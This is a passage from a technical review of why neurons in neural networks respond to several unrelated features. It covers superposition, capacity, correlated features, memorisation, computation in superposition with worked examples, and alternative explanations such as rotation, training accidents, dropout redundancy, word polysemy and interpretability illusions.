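When two neurons represent three features, one feature switches on the first neuron, another switches on the second, and the third switches on both. At the lowest values of p with five neurons and ten features, each feature switches on a different one of the ten possible pairs of neurons, much like "green" in Thorpe's code for coloured shapes.

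Between these extremes, the same layer contains both monosemantic and polysemantic neurons, as in InceptionV1. In the range from 0.2 to 0.5, the monosemantic neurons represent the three most important features.

Elhage and colleagues point out that this version has a serious weakness, because the ReLU in the hidden layer only restricts the possible codes and doesn't help with the task. If the hidden layer has biases, training makes them positive so that the neurons behave linearly. They therefore also ran an experiment in which neurons have to compute absolute values, which requires the ReLU.

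### Capacity as a budget

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, offer a general explanation for why some features share and others don't. They define a feature's capacity as the fraction of a dimension that it uses:

Cᵢ = |wᵢ|⁴ / Σ (wᵢ·wⱼ)²

Shi and colleagues show that this is the same quantity as Dᵢ. Scherlis and colleagues proved that the capacities of all features add up to at most m, so training can be seen as dividing a fixed budget among them. If extra capacity reduces the loss more for one feature than for another, moving some capacity from the second to the first lowers the total loss. At the optimum, all features that share dimensions must therefore benefit equally from a little more capacity. A feature that would benefit more than these even at full capacity gets a whole dimension, and one that would benefit less even at zero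 capacity gets none.

Features may share dimensions when capacity has diminishing returns, meaning that each increase in a feature's capacity helps less than the last. Spreading capacity over several features can then be best. If each increase helps more than the last, every feature gets either a whole dimension or none.

To find out which case applies, Scherlis and colleagues analysed a network that computes something instead of storing its input. Its target is a weighted sum of squares, v₁x₁² + v₂x₂² + …, where each feature xᵢ has mean zero and variance 1, and vᵢ is its importance. The network has m neurons, which square their inputs, and its output is their sum plus a bias. With the best bias, the expected loss is

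(κ − 1) Σ (|wᵢ|² − vᵢ)² + 2 Σ (wᵢ·wⱼ)²

with the second sum again over i ≠ j. Here κ is the kurtosis, the average of xᵢ⁴ divided by the square of the average of xᵢ². It is high for features that are usually zero and occasionally large. A high kurtosis increases the cost of representing features badly, but not the cost of interference.

When two features with v = 1 have only one neuron between them, representing one feature and dropping the other gives a loss of κ − 1. Sharing the neuron equally gives a loss of 4(κ − 1)/(κ + 1) at best, which is lower exactly when κ is above 3. Scherlis and colleagues derive the same threshold for any number of features, and it is also the kurtosis of a normal distribution.

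If a feature is present with probability p and then takes a value drawn uniformly from a range centred on zero, its kurtosis κ is 9/(5p). Sharing can therefore be worthwhile when p is below 0.6. At p = 0.1 the kurtosis is 18, and the loss in the two-feature example is 17 if one feature is dropped and 3.6 if both share. Rare features can share dimensions even if their importance differs a lot. The most important can be up to (κ − 1)/2 times as important as the least important, or 8.5 times at p = 0.1 and about 90 times at p = 0.01.

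Shi and colleagues stress that the exact threshold is specific to this network and its loss. The geometry is too. Scherlis and colleagues proved that if a code uses the full budget, its features fall into blocks at right angles to each other. In the storage model of Elhage and colleagues, these blocks tend to be small, like the pairs and triangles above, and many features have capacities close to 1/2. The squaring network instead puts all the features that share dimensions into one large block, and their capacities vary smoothly between 0 and 1.

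Neurons can be easier to interpret when blocks are small, because a suitable choice of axes then gives each neuron only a few features. A large block mixes many features in each neuron whatever the axes. Sparsity alone therefore doesn't determine how polysemantic neurons become.

### Features that occur together

All of these experiments used independent features, but the features of real text are correlated. Elhage and colleagues tested artificial pairs of features that always appeared together but varied independently in strength. When there was enough room, training put the features in each pair at right angles, so they didn't interfere. Features that never appeared together ended up in opposite directions, where their interference does no harm.

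With three correlated pairs in two dimensions, putting partners at right angles would have caused strong interference elsewhere, so they ended up side by side. When p was above about 0.05, some pairs each merged into a single direction, which stored the partners' sum and lost their difference. Above about 0.25, all three pairs had merged.

In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) replaced the artificial correlations with those of real text. They divided Wikipedia articles into chunks and recorded which of 10,000 common words each chunk contained. Then they trained the same ReLU network to reconstruct these lists. The correlations are realistic, but the researchers still chose words as the features and reconstruction as the task.

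Interference can help in this setting. "December" and "Christmas" often occur in the same chunk and have overlapping directions, so "December" raises the reading for "Christmas", usually correctly. When a chunk contains all the months, their effects on "Christmas" nearly cancel out. The network's reading for "Beatles" is close to zero when "Beatles" is the only word in the input. In real chunks that contain "Beatles", the other words improved the reading 81% of the time. If similar words appear without "Beatles", the negative bias and the ReLU suppress the false signal.

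A linear readout can benefit from features sharing dimensions when the features are correlated. For example, two features that always have the same strength can share one dimension without error. In the word data, the months form a circle in calendar order because January occurs more often with February and December than with August. Their directions overlap, but a linear readout still recovers the months with an R² of 0.98. In a network with 800 dimensions, a linear readout recovered the 522 most frequent words with an R² of at least 0.5, and another 4,073 words reached that level only with a nonlinear readout.

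How much a network uses these correlations depends on its width and how it is trained. Prieto and colleagues tested this with 12 features whose correlations form a circle. With fewer than six dimensions, the ReLU network arranged the features in a circle, as a linear network does. With six to ten, it arranged them in pairs pointing in opposite directions, and with 12, each feature had its own dimension. In another test, word directions formed clear clusters of related meaning in a layer with 200 dimensions, and weaker clusters in one with 800. Adding weight decay, a penalty on large weights, brought the clusters back. Storing many features as directions of length 1 requires large weights in total, while a code based on correlations can use smaller ones.

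A network's activation vectors can form a circle or a map even when features don't share dimensions. Prieto and colleagues trained another network to state the relative positions of pairs of American cities, for example that Seattle is north-west of Denver. The cities' vectors formed a map of the United States even though no two cities were correlated in the data. The network had stored two quantities, roughly latitude and longitude, which form a map when plotted together.

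Correlations also make the outcome of training more predictable. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) measures the correlation between the patterns of overlap in networks that started from different random weights. This correlation averaged about 0.17 to 0.18 for uncorrelated features and between 0.80 and 0.92 for features with a global pattern of correlation. This makes it harder to detect polysemantic neurons by looking for combinations of features that appear in only one network, because correlated data can produce the same combinations every time.

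### When training examples are few

Elhage and colleagues generated new data throughout training, so their networks could not memorise individual examples. *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (Henighan, Carter and colleagues, 2023) trained the same model on a fixed set of T examples. The model had only two dimensions to represent 10,000 features. Each feature was present with probability p = 0.001, so examples averaged about ten features. Every example was also scaled to the same length, which made memorising easier.

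With few examples, the feature directions looked disordered, but the examples' activation vectors formed a regular polygon with T corners, giving each example 2/T of a dimension. The network had in effect stored each example as a feature. With many examples, it stored five of the real features as a pentagon and barely represented the other 9,995.

In between, neither pattern was clear, and the error on new examples rose with more data before falling again, an effect called double descent. The study includes replications by two outside researchers, Adam Jermyn and Marius Hobbhahn, who found the same overall result. In Jermyn's version, the pentagon appeared at about 20,000 examples instead of 5,000, and neither he nor the original team could explain why.

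Memorised examples are well suited to sharing dimensions because no two are present at once. Henighan and colleagues suggest that a language model could memorise passages this way, without a separate neuron for each, but they did not test this on a language model.

Jermyn also studied what determines when a network switches from storing examples to storing features. The switch depended on how often each feature appeared in the training data, and changing the weight decay made no difference. At least in the smallest networks, the switch came when each feature appeared roughly ten times. Repeating a single example could partly reverse it. In a set of 30,000 examples, an example that appeared five times displaced one of the five features in the pentagon.

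## Computing with neurons that serve several features

Most of the small networks described so far only had to store features and return them. A layer of a language model also has to derive new features from old ones, for example that a text is both French and a question. This is harder than storage because the layer must not only keep features distinguishable but also have weights that specify which new features to produce. Each neuron also applies its nonlinear function to everything it receives, including interference. A layer performs computation in superposition when it uses the sparsity of its inputs to compute more nonlinear functions than it has neurons.

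### Absolute values and inhibition

Elhage and colleagues trained networks to output the absolute value of every input feature. A feature that is present has a strength between −1 and 1. Each network has one layer of ReLU neurons, and each output has its own bias and ReLU. Two neurons are enough for one feature, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). With three features and six neurons, the network learned exactly this solution.

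The researchers then gave a network 100 features but only 40 neurons, enough for 20 features at two neurons each. Each feature was 0.8 times as important as the one before. When p, the probability that a feature was present, was at least 0.3, every neuron served a single feature. At p = 0.03 a small group of neurons served many of the less important features, and at p = 0.001 every neuron served many. In between, a typical shared neuron had a large weight for one feature and small weights for a few others. Such a neuron looks monosemantic to anyone who checks only its strongest responses.

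One of these networks used an uneven form of sharing. A neuron computes ReLU(2x₁ − ½x₂), then adds half of its value to the first output and twice its value to the second:

| Input | Neuron | Added to output 1 | Added to output 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 1 | 2 | 1 (correct) | 4 (should be 0) |
| x₂ = −1 | ½ | ¼ (should be 0) | 1 (correct) |

With equal weights, both errors would be 1. The uneven weights reduce one error to ¼ and raise the other to 4, but a second neuron cancels the larger error. This neuron is active when x₁ is positive and pushes output 2 down so strongly that the total becomes negative, which the output ReLU turns into zero. If both features are present, this inhibition can also erase a real signal, but that rarely happens when features are sparse.

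### Every AND from random connections

In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) asked how much a layer could compute in this way. In their main task, each of d features is present (1) or absent (0), and the layer must make the AND of every pair readable. A neuron can compute the AND of one pair as ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), which is 1 if both features are present and 0 otherwise. With 1,000 features, using one neuron for each pair would take 499,500 neurons.

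One construction connects each neuron to a random subset of the features, with a weight of 1 for each connection and a bias of −1, so a neuron outputs zero unless at least two of its features are present. To read the AND of two features, a linear readout averages all the neurons connected to both.

Suppose there are 1,000 features, four of them present, and 10,000 neurons, each connected to any given feature with probability 0.1. About 100 neurons are connected to both members of a given pair. If both members are present, each of these neurons has a value of at least 1, plus 1 for every other present feature it is connected to. If only one member is present, the neuron is zero unless it is also connected to another present feature. The average readings are:

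| Members of the pair present | Other features present | Average reading |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 2 | 1.2 |
| One | 3 | 0.3 |
| Neither | 4 | 0.06 |

Averaging over 100 neurons usually keeps the readings within about 0.05 of these values, so a threshold of 0.75 gives the right answer for nearly every pair and input. The layer has about 50 times as many readable ANDs as neurons.

Hänni and colleagues proved that, when a fixed number of features are present, a width of order log⁸ d / ε² is enough to keep every error below ε. This width grows very slowly with d, but Shi and colleagues calculate that log₂⁸ d is already about 25 billion for a million features, before multiplying by 1/ε². That is less than the 500 billion pairs of features, but far more neurons than any layer of a real model has. The example above needs far fewer, partly because it only has to work for nearly all inputs.

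If the input features already share dimensions, the required width grows faster, roughly as √d, and the layer must estimate each feature before combining it with others. Both steps are linear and fit into one weight matrix, but every estimate contains some interference.

The connections can even be random. Suppose every weight is randomly 1 or −1 and there is no bias. The AND of two features can then be read by averaging the neurons where their two weights have the same sign and subtracting the average of the neurons where the signs differ. If only one feature is present, both averages are ½, so the difference is 0. If both are present, the neurons with equal signs have values of 2 or 0, which average 1, and the others are all 0, so the difference is 1. An untrained layer therefore makes these ANDs readable, whether or not any later layer uses them. Hänni and colleagues proved a similar result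 for normally distributed weights.

In a deep network, the error of one layer becomes part of the input to the next and can grow exponentially. Hänni and colleagues therefore alternate computing layers with layers that round each feature back towards 0 or 1. With this correction, a network of width about d^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors and a factor for sparsity, can imitate a deep circuit with d features per layer. If real models correct errors in this way, small changes to an activation vector should have little effect on the output. Hänni and colleagues cite an experiment that found this effect in GPT-2 small, but they call it weak evidence. Their theory also assumes that features are sparse and either present or absent. They acknowledge that this whole view of what networks compute could turn out to be "thoroughly confused".

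### Why computing takes more width than storing

The number of features a layer can represent grows exponentially with its width, as long as few are present at once. In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) proved that computing with features requires many more neurons than representing them, even for a task as simple as reordering them.

There are d! orders for d features. If one architecture can produce any of these orders by changing only its parameters, the parameters need at least d! settings. Specifying one setting takes log₂(d!) bits, which is roughly d log₂ d. For a million features, log₂(d!) is about 18.5 million bits. If all the parameters are in one square weight matrix with 16 bits per entry, the matrix needs about 1.16 million entries, so the layer needs at least 1,075 neurons. The width needed just to represent features grows only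 with the logarithm of their number, which for a million features is about 20 in base 2.

The same argument applies to a list of d′ ANDs, because the outputs can appear in any order. The width must be at least of order √(d′ log d′), so a layer with m neurons can compute at most on the order of m²/log m features. Adler and Shavit conclude that the number of parameters is a good guide to how many features a network computes. Here the number of bits in the weights limits how many features a network can compute, whereas interference between directions limited how many it could store.

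The bound's most important assumption is that one architecture must be able to perform every task in a large family. A network built for a single task may be much smaller. The bound on width, unlike the bound on bits, also assumes a fixed number of layers and a fixed number of bits per parameter. It doesn't depend on the activation function, and it holds even if only two inputs are present at a time and the network makes mistakes on a fixed share (less than half) of a specified set of inputs.

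Hänni's construction needs fewer neurons than this bound but doesn't contradict it. Computing the AND of every pair is one fixed task, so the layer's weights don't have to specify which ANDs to compute. The separate readout for each pair specifies that, and the readout's weights don't count towards the layer's width.

Adler and Shavit also designed a network that comes close to their bound. It has on the order of √d′ · log d′ neurons, makes no errors when at most two inputs are present, and can be chained with others like it. An input that affects only a few outputs goes to overlapping groups of neurons assigned to those outputs. According to Shi and colleagues, a later study found signs of the same routing in the weights of small networks trained to compute ANDs.

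### What training finds for ANDs

These constructions show what weights could do, but training may produce different weights. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained networks on Hänni's task with 100 features, three of them present at a time. The networks had 1,000 neurons to handle 4,950 pairs of features. The loss gave equal total weight to each of three groups, the pairs with neither, one or both features present, because the many pairs with neither would otherwise have dominated.

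The networks solved the task, but not with sparse connections. Every neuron had a sizeable weight for every feature, typically either 0.1 (about three quarters of the weights) or −0.25. For any pair of features, this divides the neurons into four groups. With a bias of 0.05 and no other features present, their values are:

| Features present | Both weights 0.1 | Only the first 0.1 | Only the second 0.1 | Both weights −0.25 |
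|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Only the first | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the second | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Both | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If we add the two outer columns, subtract the two inner ones and multiply the result by four, we get 0, 0, 0 and 1, which is AND. Other combinations of the same columns give other logical functions, such as OR.

Newgas argues that this dense code has less error than Hänni's sparse construction when few features are present. Every neuron in the dense code contributes to each AND, rather than only a small fraction of them, so the readout averages away more of the noise from other features. When ten or more of the 100 features were present, training began to produce cruder solutions, such as adding 0.4 for each member of the pair that is present. Training produced the dense code even when there were enough neurons to give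 every pair its own, so a shortage of neurons is not the only reason for sharing in this task.

### The dispute over compressed computation

A different task led to a disagreement over whether training produces computation in superposition. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 50 neurons to compute x + ReLU(x) for each of 100 sparse features, as a test case for a method that splits a network's weights into separate mechanisms. A fixed random matrix mapped the features to directions in a 1,000-dimensional residual stream, which the neurons read from and wrote to.

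With 100 features and 50 neurons, the obvious solution is to give 50 of the features one neuron each and ignore the rest. The trained network had a lower loss than this solution, and several neurons contributed to each feature, so it seemed to compute 100 functions with 50 neurons. Braun and colleagues suspected that the network's solution relied less on sparsity than computation in superposition should, so they called it "compressed computation" to distinguish the two.

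Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to the residual stream. The random directions are nearly perpendicular, but not exactly. If two of them overlap by 0.05, the stream carries 5% of one feature into the output for the other, and the neurons can reduce the loss by cancelling it. Bhagat and colleagues showed that the task is equivalent to training the neurons alone on the target

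y = ReLU(x) + Mx

where the matrix M contains these unintended mixtures.

When they set M to zero, the network no longer beat the obvious solution on sparse inputs. A network trained with the mixtures also lost its advantage as soon as they continued training without them, so M did more than help training find a good solution. When they replaced the original M with random matrices, the loss fell as the typical size of the entries rose to about 0.03, then increased again. The neurons mostly read and wrote 50 directions associated with the largest eigenvalues of M. Bhagat and colleagues didn't fully explain the trained network, since weights they derived from M alone beat the obvious solution but not the trained weights. Shi and colleagues add that the published curves come from single runs without error bars.

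### Changing the loss

In *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) removed the residual connection, so the target was ReLU(x). Their network has 100 inputs, 50 ReLU neurons without biases and a linear output layer. Each feature is present with probability 0.02, so two are present on average. Heimersheim also worked on the two earlier studies.

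With squared error, training again found the obvious solution, computing half the features almost perfectly and ignoring the rest. With the fourth power of the error, the network computed all 100 about equally well. The fourth power favours many small errors over a few large ones. For example, one error of 1 and sixteen errors of ¼ have the same sum of squares, but their sums of fourth powers are 1 and 1/16. Every other exponent tested above 2, from 2.5 to 8, also spread the error evenly over the features.

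Squared error doesn't reward sharing here, for the same reason as when a linear readout had to recover stored features. The output layer is linear, so 50 neurons can account for at most half the total variance of the 100 independent targets, and the obvious solution already comes within 1% of this limit. This also helps explain the earlier dispute, because the mixtures in M make the targets vary more in some directions than others, and a network can reduce its squared error by covering the 50 directions with the most variance. The absolute-value network of Elhage and colleagues isn't subject to the limit because its outputs have ReLUs, which may be why it shared neurons even with squared error.

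The limit also applies to the network trained on fourth powers, so its total squared error can't be much lower than that of the obvious solution. The network makes many small errors instead of a few large ones, which is an improvement if small errors matter little or if a later layer can remove them.

Borobia and colleagues found a similar difference between the losses in small networks with twice as many features as neurons. They calculated how many features could be present at once before a linear readout with a threshold was bound to fail for at least one feature on some input. With the fourth-power loss, the readout could handle four features at a width of 50 and ten at a width of 400. With squared error, it could never handle more than one. With untrained random codes, it could handle three and eight at those widths, so training with the fourth-power loss added only one or two features.

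### A worked example: 100 features on 50 neurons

The network that Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim trained on fourth powers is simple enough to follow from input to output. Its input weights fall into two groups, around 0.34 and around −0.02. The neurons whose weights for a feature are near 0.34 form that feature's codeword. Each codeword contains 5 to 7 neurons, and each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 codewords. Two features share about half a neuron on average.

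Suppose a single feature is present with strength 1 and its codeword has five neurons. Those five neurons have values around 0.34. The other 45 receive about −0.02, which their ReLUs turn into zero. The output layer combines the five active neurons into a large value for the right feature and small values for features whose codewords overlap with it. If the strength is −1, the five codeword neurons are zero and the others receive only about 0.02 each, so all the outputs stay small, as they should, because the ReLU of a negative number is zero.

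No single neuron identifies the feature, since each of the five also belongs to about ten other codewords. To test whether the combination does, the researchers took every pair of features with codewords of equal length and placed the values that the first feature produced on its codeword neurons onto the second feature's codeword neurons. The largest output was always the one for the second feature. The output layer therefore identifies a feature by which neurons are active, not by their exact values.

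They also replaced the trained output layer with a scaled pseudoinverse of the input weights, the standard way to undo a linear map as far as possible. This raised the loss by only 15%. They then rebuilt the whole network from its list of codewords and three numbers: one weight for neurons in a codeword, one for neurons outside it, and a scale for the output layer. This version's loss was 1.13 times that of the trained network, while the obvious solution's was about 28 times.

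The particular choice of neurons for each feature hardly matters as long as the overlaps between features are small and even. The researchers designed new codes with such overlaps, giving each feature five neurons and each neuron the same number of features. The best code had 1.12 times the trained network's loss, while codes they hadn't adjusted to reduce overlap had 1.7 to 2 times.

The network still makes a systematic error, because its output for a present feature is only about 81% of the correct value. Scaling down the outputs also reduces the interference on all the absent features, and the fourth-power loss makes this worthwhile.

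The large weights are not all equal, and making them equal increases the loss. Neurons that belong to more codewords tend to have smaller weights, which accounts for about two thirds of the variation, but the rest is unexplained. Another network, with 1,000 features and 500 neurons, spread its error almost as evenly, but the researchers didn't check whether it used the same kind of code.

The codewords resemble the random subsets in Hänni's construction, although this network computes ReLUs of single features rather than ANDs of pairs. The code also depends on an unusual fourth-power loss, whereas language models train on cross-entropy. In *neural networks learn bloom filters*, Gibson (2026) found a similar code with a loss closely related to cross-entropy. Gibson's network received a few tokens from a large vocabulary, with varying strengths, and had to give each of them the same probability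 and all others none. Training assigned every token a seemingly random set of neurons. The layer switched on all the neurons belonging to the input tokens and evened out their values, and a token received a high probability if all of its neurons were on. This method is called a Bloom filter, and programmers use it to store sets compactly. The trained network occasionally made the typical Bloom filter mistake of including an extra token because other tokens had switched on all of its neurons. Gibson notes that there is no evidence that language models use Bloom filters.

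## Other reasons a neuron responds to unrelated things

A network can share neurons between features even when it has plenty of neurons, as Newgas's networks for computing ANDs did. Researchers have proposed several other reasons why a neuron in a language model might respond, or seem to respond, to unrelated things. Each could apply in a layer with fewer features than neurons.

### Rotated features

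Suppose a layer has two neurons and two features with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), so each neuron responds to one feature. Rotating both directions by 45° gives (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Both neurons now respond to both features, but the directions are still perpendicular, and rotating them back recovers each feature exactly. Shi and colleagues use this example to explain why they define superposition by the overlap between feature directions, which a rotation doesn't change, rather than by what individual neurons respond to.

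A layer of ReLU neurons can't use this code, because a ReLU never outputs a negative value. Two directions with no negative entries can be perpendicular only if no neuron responds to both features. Features can still share neurons if their directions are less than 90° apart, as in the three-neuron example with French text and questions, where both features can still be read exactly. Gated MLPs, which Llama models use, don't have this restriction because their neurons can take negative values.

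Mixing two inputs can also be the natural way to compute something. A neuron starts by adding up its inputs, so it can't multiply x and y directly, but

xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4

Two neurons that square their inputs are enough to multiply x and y, if one receives x + y and the other x − y. For x = 3 and y = 2, they give 25 and 1, and (25 − 1)/4 is 6. Both neurons respond to both x and y, even though there are as many neurons as inputs. Apart from scale, x + y and x − y are x and y rotated by 45°. We could also say that the sum and the difference are the real features, in which case each neuron responds to only one feature.

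*Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety A Review* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) describes rotation as the trivial explanation of polysemantic neurons. This explanation works best for features that a network has some reason to combine. It's less clear why a network would combine Korean text with academic citations.

### Accidents of training

A network starts training with random weights, so the neuron with the largest weight for "dog" may by chance also have the largest weight for "aeroplane". If training strengthens the largest weight for each concept, that neuron can end up representing both, even though other neurons are free. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte et al., 2024) calls this incidental polysemanticity.

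An earlier report on the same work, *Incidental polysemanticity*, derives the effect in a variant of the small storage network of Elhage and colleagues. There are at least as many neurons as features, each input contains exactly one feature, and the loss includes a penalty of λ times the sum of the activations' absolute values. If we ignore interference and constant factors, two forces act on each positive weight w in a feature's direction wᵢ. The reconstruction error increases it by (1 − |wᵢ|²)w, which is proportional to its size, while the penalty reduces it by the fixed amount λ. The weight grows only if

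w > λ/(1 − |wᵢ|²)

Suppose λ is 0.001 and the direction's squared length is 0.99. The threshold is then 0.1, so a weight of 0.15 grows and a weight of 0.05 shrinks. As the small weights disappear, the direction's length gets closer to 1 and the threshold rises, until only one weight is left. The feature then has a single neuron, usually the one that had the largest weight at the start.

In a layer with m neurons, two features start with their largest weights on the same neuron with probability 1/m. With d features there are about d²/2 pairs, so about d²/(2m) pairs collide. In half of these collisions the two weights have the same sign, so the features interfere and training removes at least one of them from the neuron. In the other half the signs are opposite, so the ReLU at the output removes the interference and nothing in training moves the features to different neurons. This leaves about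 d²/(4m) polysemantic neurons.

For 256 features, the formula predicts 64 polysemantic neurons in a layer of 256, and four in a layer of 4,096. The researchers trained networks across this range of widths, and the results followed the formula fairly closely. A layer of 256 has enough neurons to give each feature its own, but the formula still predicts one polysemantic neuron at a width of about 16,000. Removing accidental sharing by widening a layer therefore takes many more neurons. The researchers suggest splitting a shared neuron into two copies, halving their output weights, adding a little noise to their input weights and training further, in the hope that each copy keeps one feature. They didn't test this method.

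The result may depend heavily on the rule that each input contains one feature. In the discussion below the report, a reader predicted that polysemanticity would fall sharply, perhaps to zero, if features sometimes appeared together, because sharing a neuron would then cause errors. The researchers replied that most unrelated features rarely appear together in practice, but agreed that someone should test the prediction. They acknowledge that this kind of penalty on activations is not very common, but the later paper finds that random noise in the neurons can also produce incidental polysemanticity, so the penalty isn't essential.

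Other experiments suggest that the course of training matters. Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) made small networks more monosemantic without increasing their loss by changing which local minimum training reached. A local minimum is a set of weights that no small change can improve. Some of the polysemantic neurons in their original networks were therefore not needed to reach the same loss.

When two features end up on one neuron with opposite signs, their directions overlap completely, so overlapping directions don't prove a shortage either. Shi and colleagues consider a layer with more recoverable features than dimensions to be stronger evidence.

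### Protection against noise

Some networks train with dropout, which switches off a random fraction of the neurons at each step. If a feature has only one neuron, the network loses the feature whenever that neuron is off. A network can avoid this by spreading each feature over several neurons. Marshall and Kirchner (2024) argue in *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory* that this encourages polysemanticity.

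A network could instead give each feature its own spare neuron, but mixing features takes fewer neurons. In the three-neuron example, the first neuron responds to French, the second to questions and the third to both. If one neuron is missing and we know which, we can always recover both features from the other two. Separate spares would take four neurons. Dropout doesn't indicate which neurons are missing, so a real network would need more redundancy than this, but mixing can still save neurons.

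The benefit of error correction grows with depth. If each of N layers loses a fraction D of its neurons, only (1 − D)ᴺ of the original capacity survives without redundancy. With an error-correcting code, each layer can repair the damage before passing the information on, so 1 − D survives however many layers there are. For example, if ten layers each lose 20% of their neurons, 11% of the capacity survives without error correction and 80% survives with it.

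Marshall and Kirchner tested this with networks that compress and reconstruct images. They measured how much the activations varied along different directions, since a redundant code has most of its variation in a few directions. More dropout generally produced this pattern, especially in middle and late layers. This is good evidence that dropout leads to redundancy, but weaker evidence that it leads to polysemantic neurons. Like Conklin's estimator, the measure can't detect whether features share neurons.

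The same measure gives little evidence that redundancy is the main cause in language models. In GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, the variation fell off slowly from one direction to the next, which suggests relatively little redundancy. Unlike superposition, redundancy reduces the number of features a network can represent, because it uses extra neurons for each one.

### One word with two meanings

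A neuron that responds to both lenders and riversides may simply respond to the word "bank". Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, tested how much of the overlap between neurons' responses comes from shared words. They chose 407 nouns and verbs with two clearly different meanings and took sentences from a collection in which people had labelled the meaning of each word. They then compared the MLP activations for pairs of sentences of four kinds:

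| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Same word | "bank" (lender) and "bank" (lender) | "bank" (lender) and "bank" (river) |
| Different word | a word and its synonym | two unrelated words |

If S is the average similarity for each kind of pair, their measure is

R = (S(same word, different meaning) − S(different word, same meaning)) / (S(same word, same meaning) − S(different word, different meaning))

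A positive R means that sharing a word makes the activations more similar than sharing a meaning does. Suppose a shared word adds a to the similarity and a shared meaning adds b. If the two effects add up, as Ait Hou and Hwa found they roughly do, then R is (a − b)/(a + b). In Llama 2 70B, for example, R is 0.45, which means that the word accounts for about 72% of the combined effect, not 45%, and the meaning for 28%.

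R was positive in all nine models tested, which had between 110 million and 70 billion parameters. Part of the reason is that both meanings of "bank" enter the model as the same vector, and only the surrounding words distinguish them. R is between 0.71 and 0.89 for these input vectors alone. In GPT-2 it falls from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last, as expected if the model gradually determines which meaning applies. Much of the effect is also confined to a few directions. Removing 20 directions, at most 1% of the dimensions, closed 37% to 51% of the gap between same-word and same-meaning pairs in GPT-2 and Pythia-1B.

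The same problem affects sparse autoencoders, which researchers use to separate the features that share neurons. Depending on the layer and model, 18% to 36% of the autoencoder features active for an ambiguous word responded about equally to both meanings. For GPT-2, an autoencoder with 128,000 features did no better overall than one with 32,000, so a lack of features doesn't seem to be the cause.

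Ait Hou and Hwa conclude that these features represent word forms, but a feature can respond equally to two meanings of a word without representing the word's form. One of their examples is a GPT-2 feature that doesn't distinguish between the meanings of 232 words, including "foot", "church" and "kick". These words don't share a form, and the feature is active on 47.5% of all inputs, so it probably represents something much more general than a word.

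Shared words also explain only some polysemantic neurons. When Ait Hou and Hwa corrected a standard polysemanticity score to account for neurons that detect particular words, the correction reclassified 6.5% of the polysemantic neurons in one middle layer of GPT-2 and an average of 10.4% across layers. They describe this as a conservative estimate and don't deny that superposition exists. The neuron that responds to Korean text, citations, English dialogue and HTTP requests is hard to explain this way, because those inputs have no obvious word in common.

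### Patterns that aren't there

Researchers often decide what a neuron represents by looking at the inputs that activate it most. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* that this can be misleading. They studied BERT, an early language model, using sentences from four sources. For neuron 221 in the last layer, the top sentences from the question site Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from a set of Wikipedia passages described events and began with a date, while those from novels described characters taking objects out of coats and briefcases.

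The researchers then showed people sets of ten sentences without telling them whether these were top examples or a random sample. Two people judged each set. Both found a pattern in:

| Sentences | Sets with a pattern |
|---|---|
| Top examples for a neuron | 80% |
| Top examples for a random direction | 82% |
| Random sample | 14% |

Nobody trained the random directions to represent anything, so a convincing set of top examples is weak evidence that a neuron represents the pattern in them. Bolukbasi and colleagues explain the patterns partly by how BERT gives similar sentences similar vectors. The sentences furthest along any direction are often close to each other, so they tend to have something in common. Sentences from different sources also occupy different regions, so changing the source changes the pattern. Neurons had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four sources. Some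 of the patterns may also have come from the annotators, since one recorded 0.56 patterns per set and another 1.6.

This result may not hold for MLP neurons, because the BERT "neurons" in this study are positions in the residual stream. The axes there have no special status, so we would expect them to look much like random directions. Some directions in BERT did have a stable meaning. For 1.9% of the combinations of a neuron and a common word, the word became steadily more frequent, or steadily less frequent, along the neuron's axis in all four sources, far more than chance would produce.

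People can also miss the pattern in what a neuron responds to. To someone who had never heard of prime numbers, a neuron that responded to 7, 23 and 61 would look polysemantic.

### How to tell the causes apart

The causes lead to different predictions, so experiments could in principle separate them:

| Cause | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Shortage of dimensions | The layer has more recoverable features than dimensions, and neurons share less as the layer gets wider |
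| Rotation | A change of axes gives every feature an axis of its own |
| Accident | Networks with different starting weights combine different features, and some sharing remains even when there are several neurons per feature |
| Protection against noise | Features stay readable when some neurons are missing, and noisier training increases sharing |
| Shared words | The neuron responds to a word in all its meanings, but not to synonyms |
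| Observer's error | The pattern disappears with new data, or random directions show equally good patterns |

Most of these tests are hard to apply to a language model. Counting the recoverable features would be the most direct test for a shortage, but nobody has a complete list of a model's features, and the count depends on what we call a feature. Comparing networks trained from different starting weights can give evidence against accident, but it doesn't identify the cause. *Signal in the Noise* (2026) found some of the same interference between unrelated features in Pythia-70M and GPT-2 small, which were trained separately. Accidents of initialisation are unlikely to explain that, but a shortage of dimensions or correlations in the training text could.

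Several causes may also affect the same neuron. For instance, a layer could have too few dimensions for its features, while chance determines which features share a neuron. Bereska and Gavves adopt superposition as their working hypothesis, but according to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much each cause contributes to the polysemantic neurons of a trained model.

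## What probes find in trained language models

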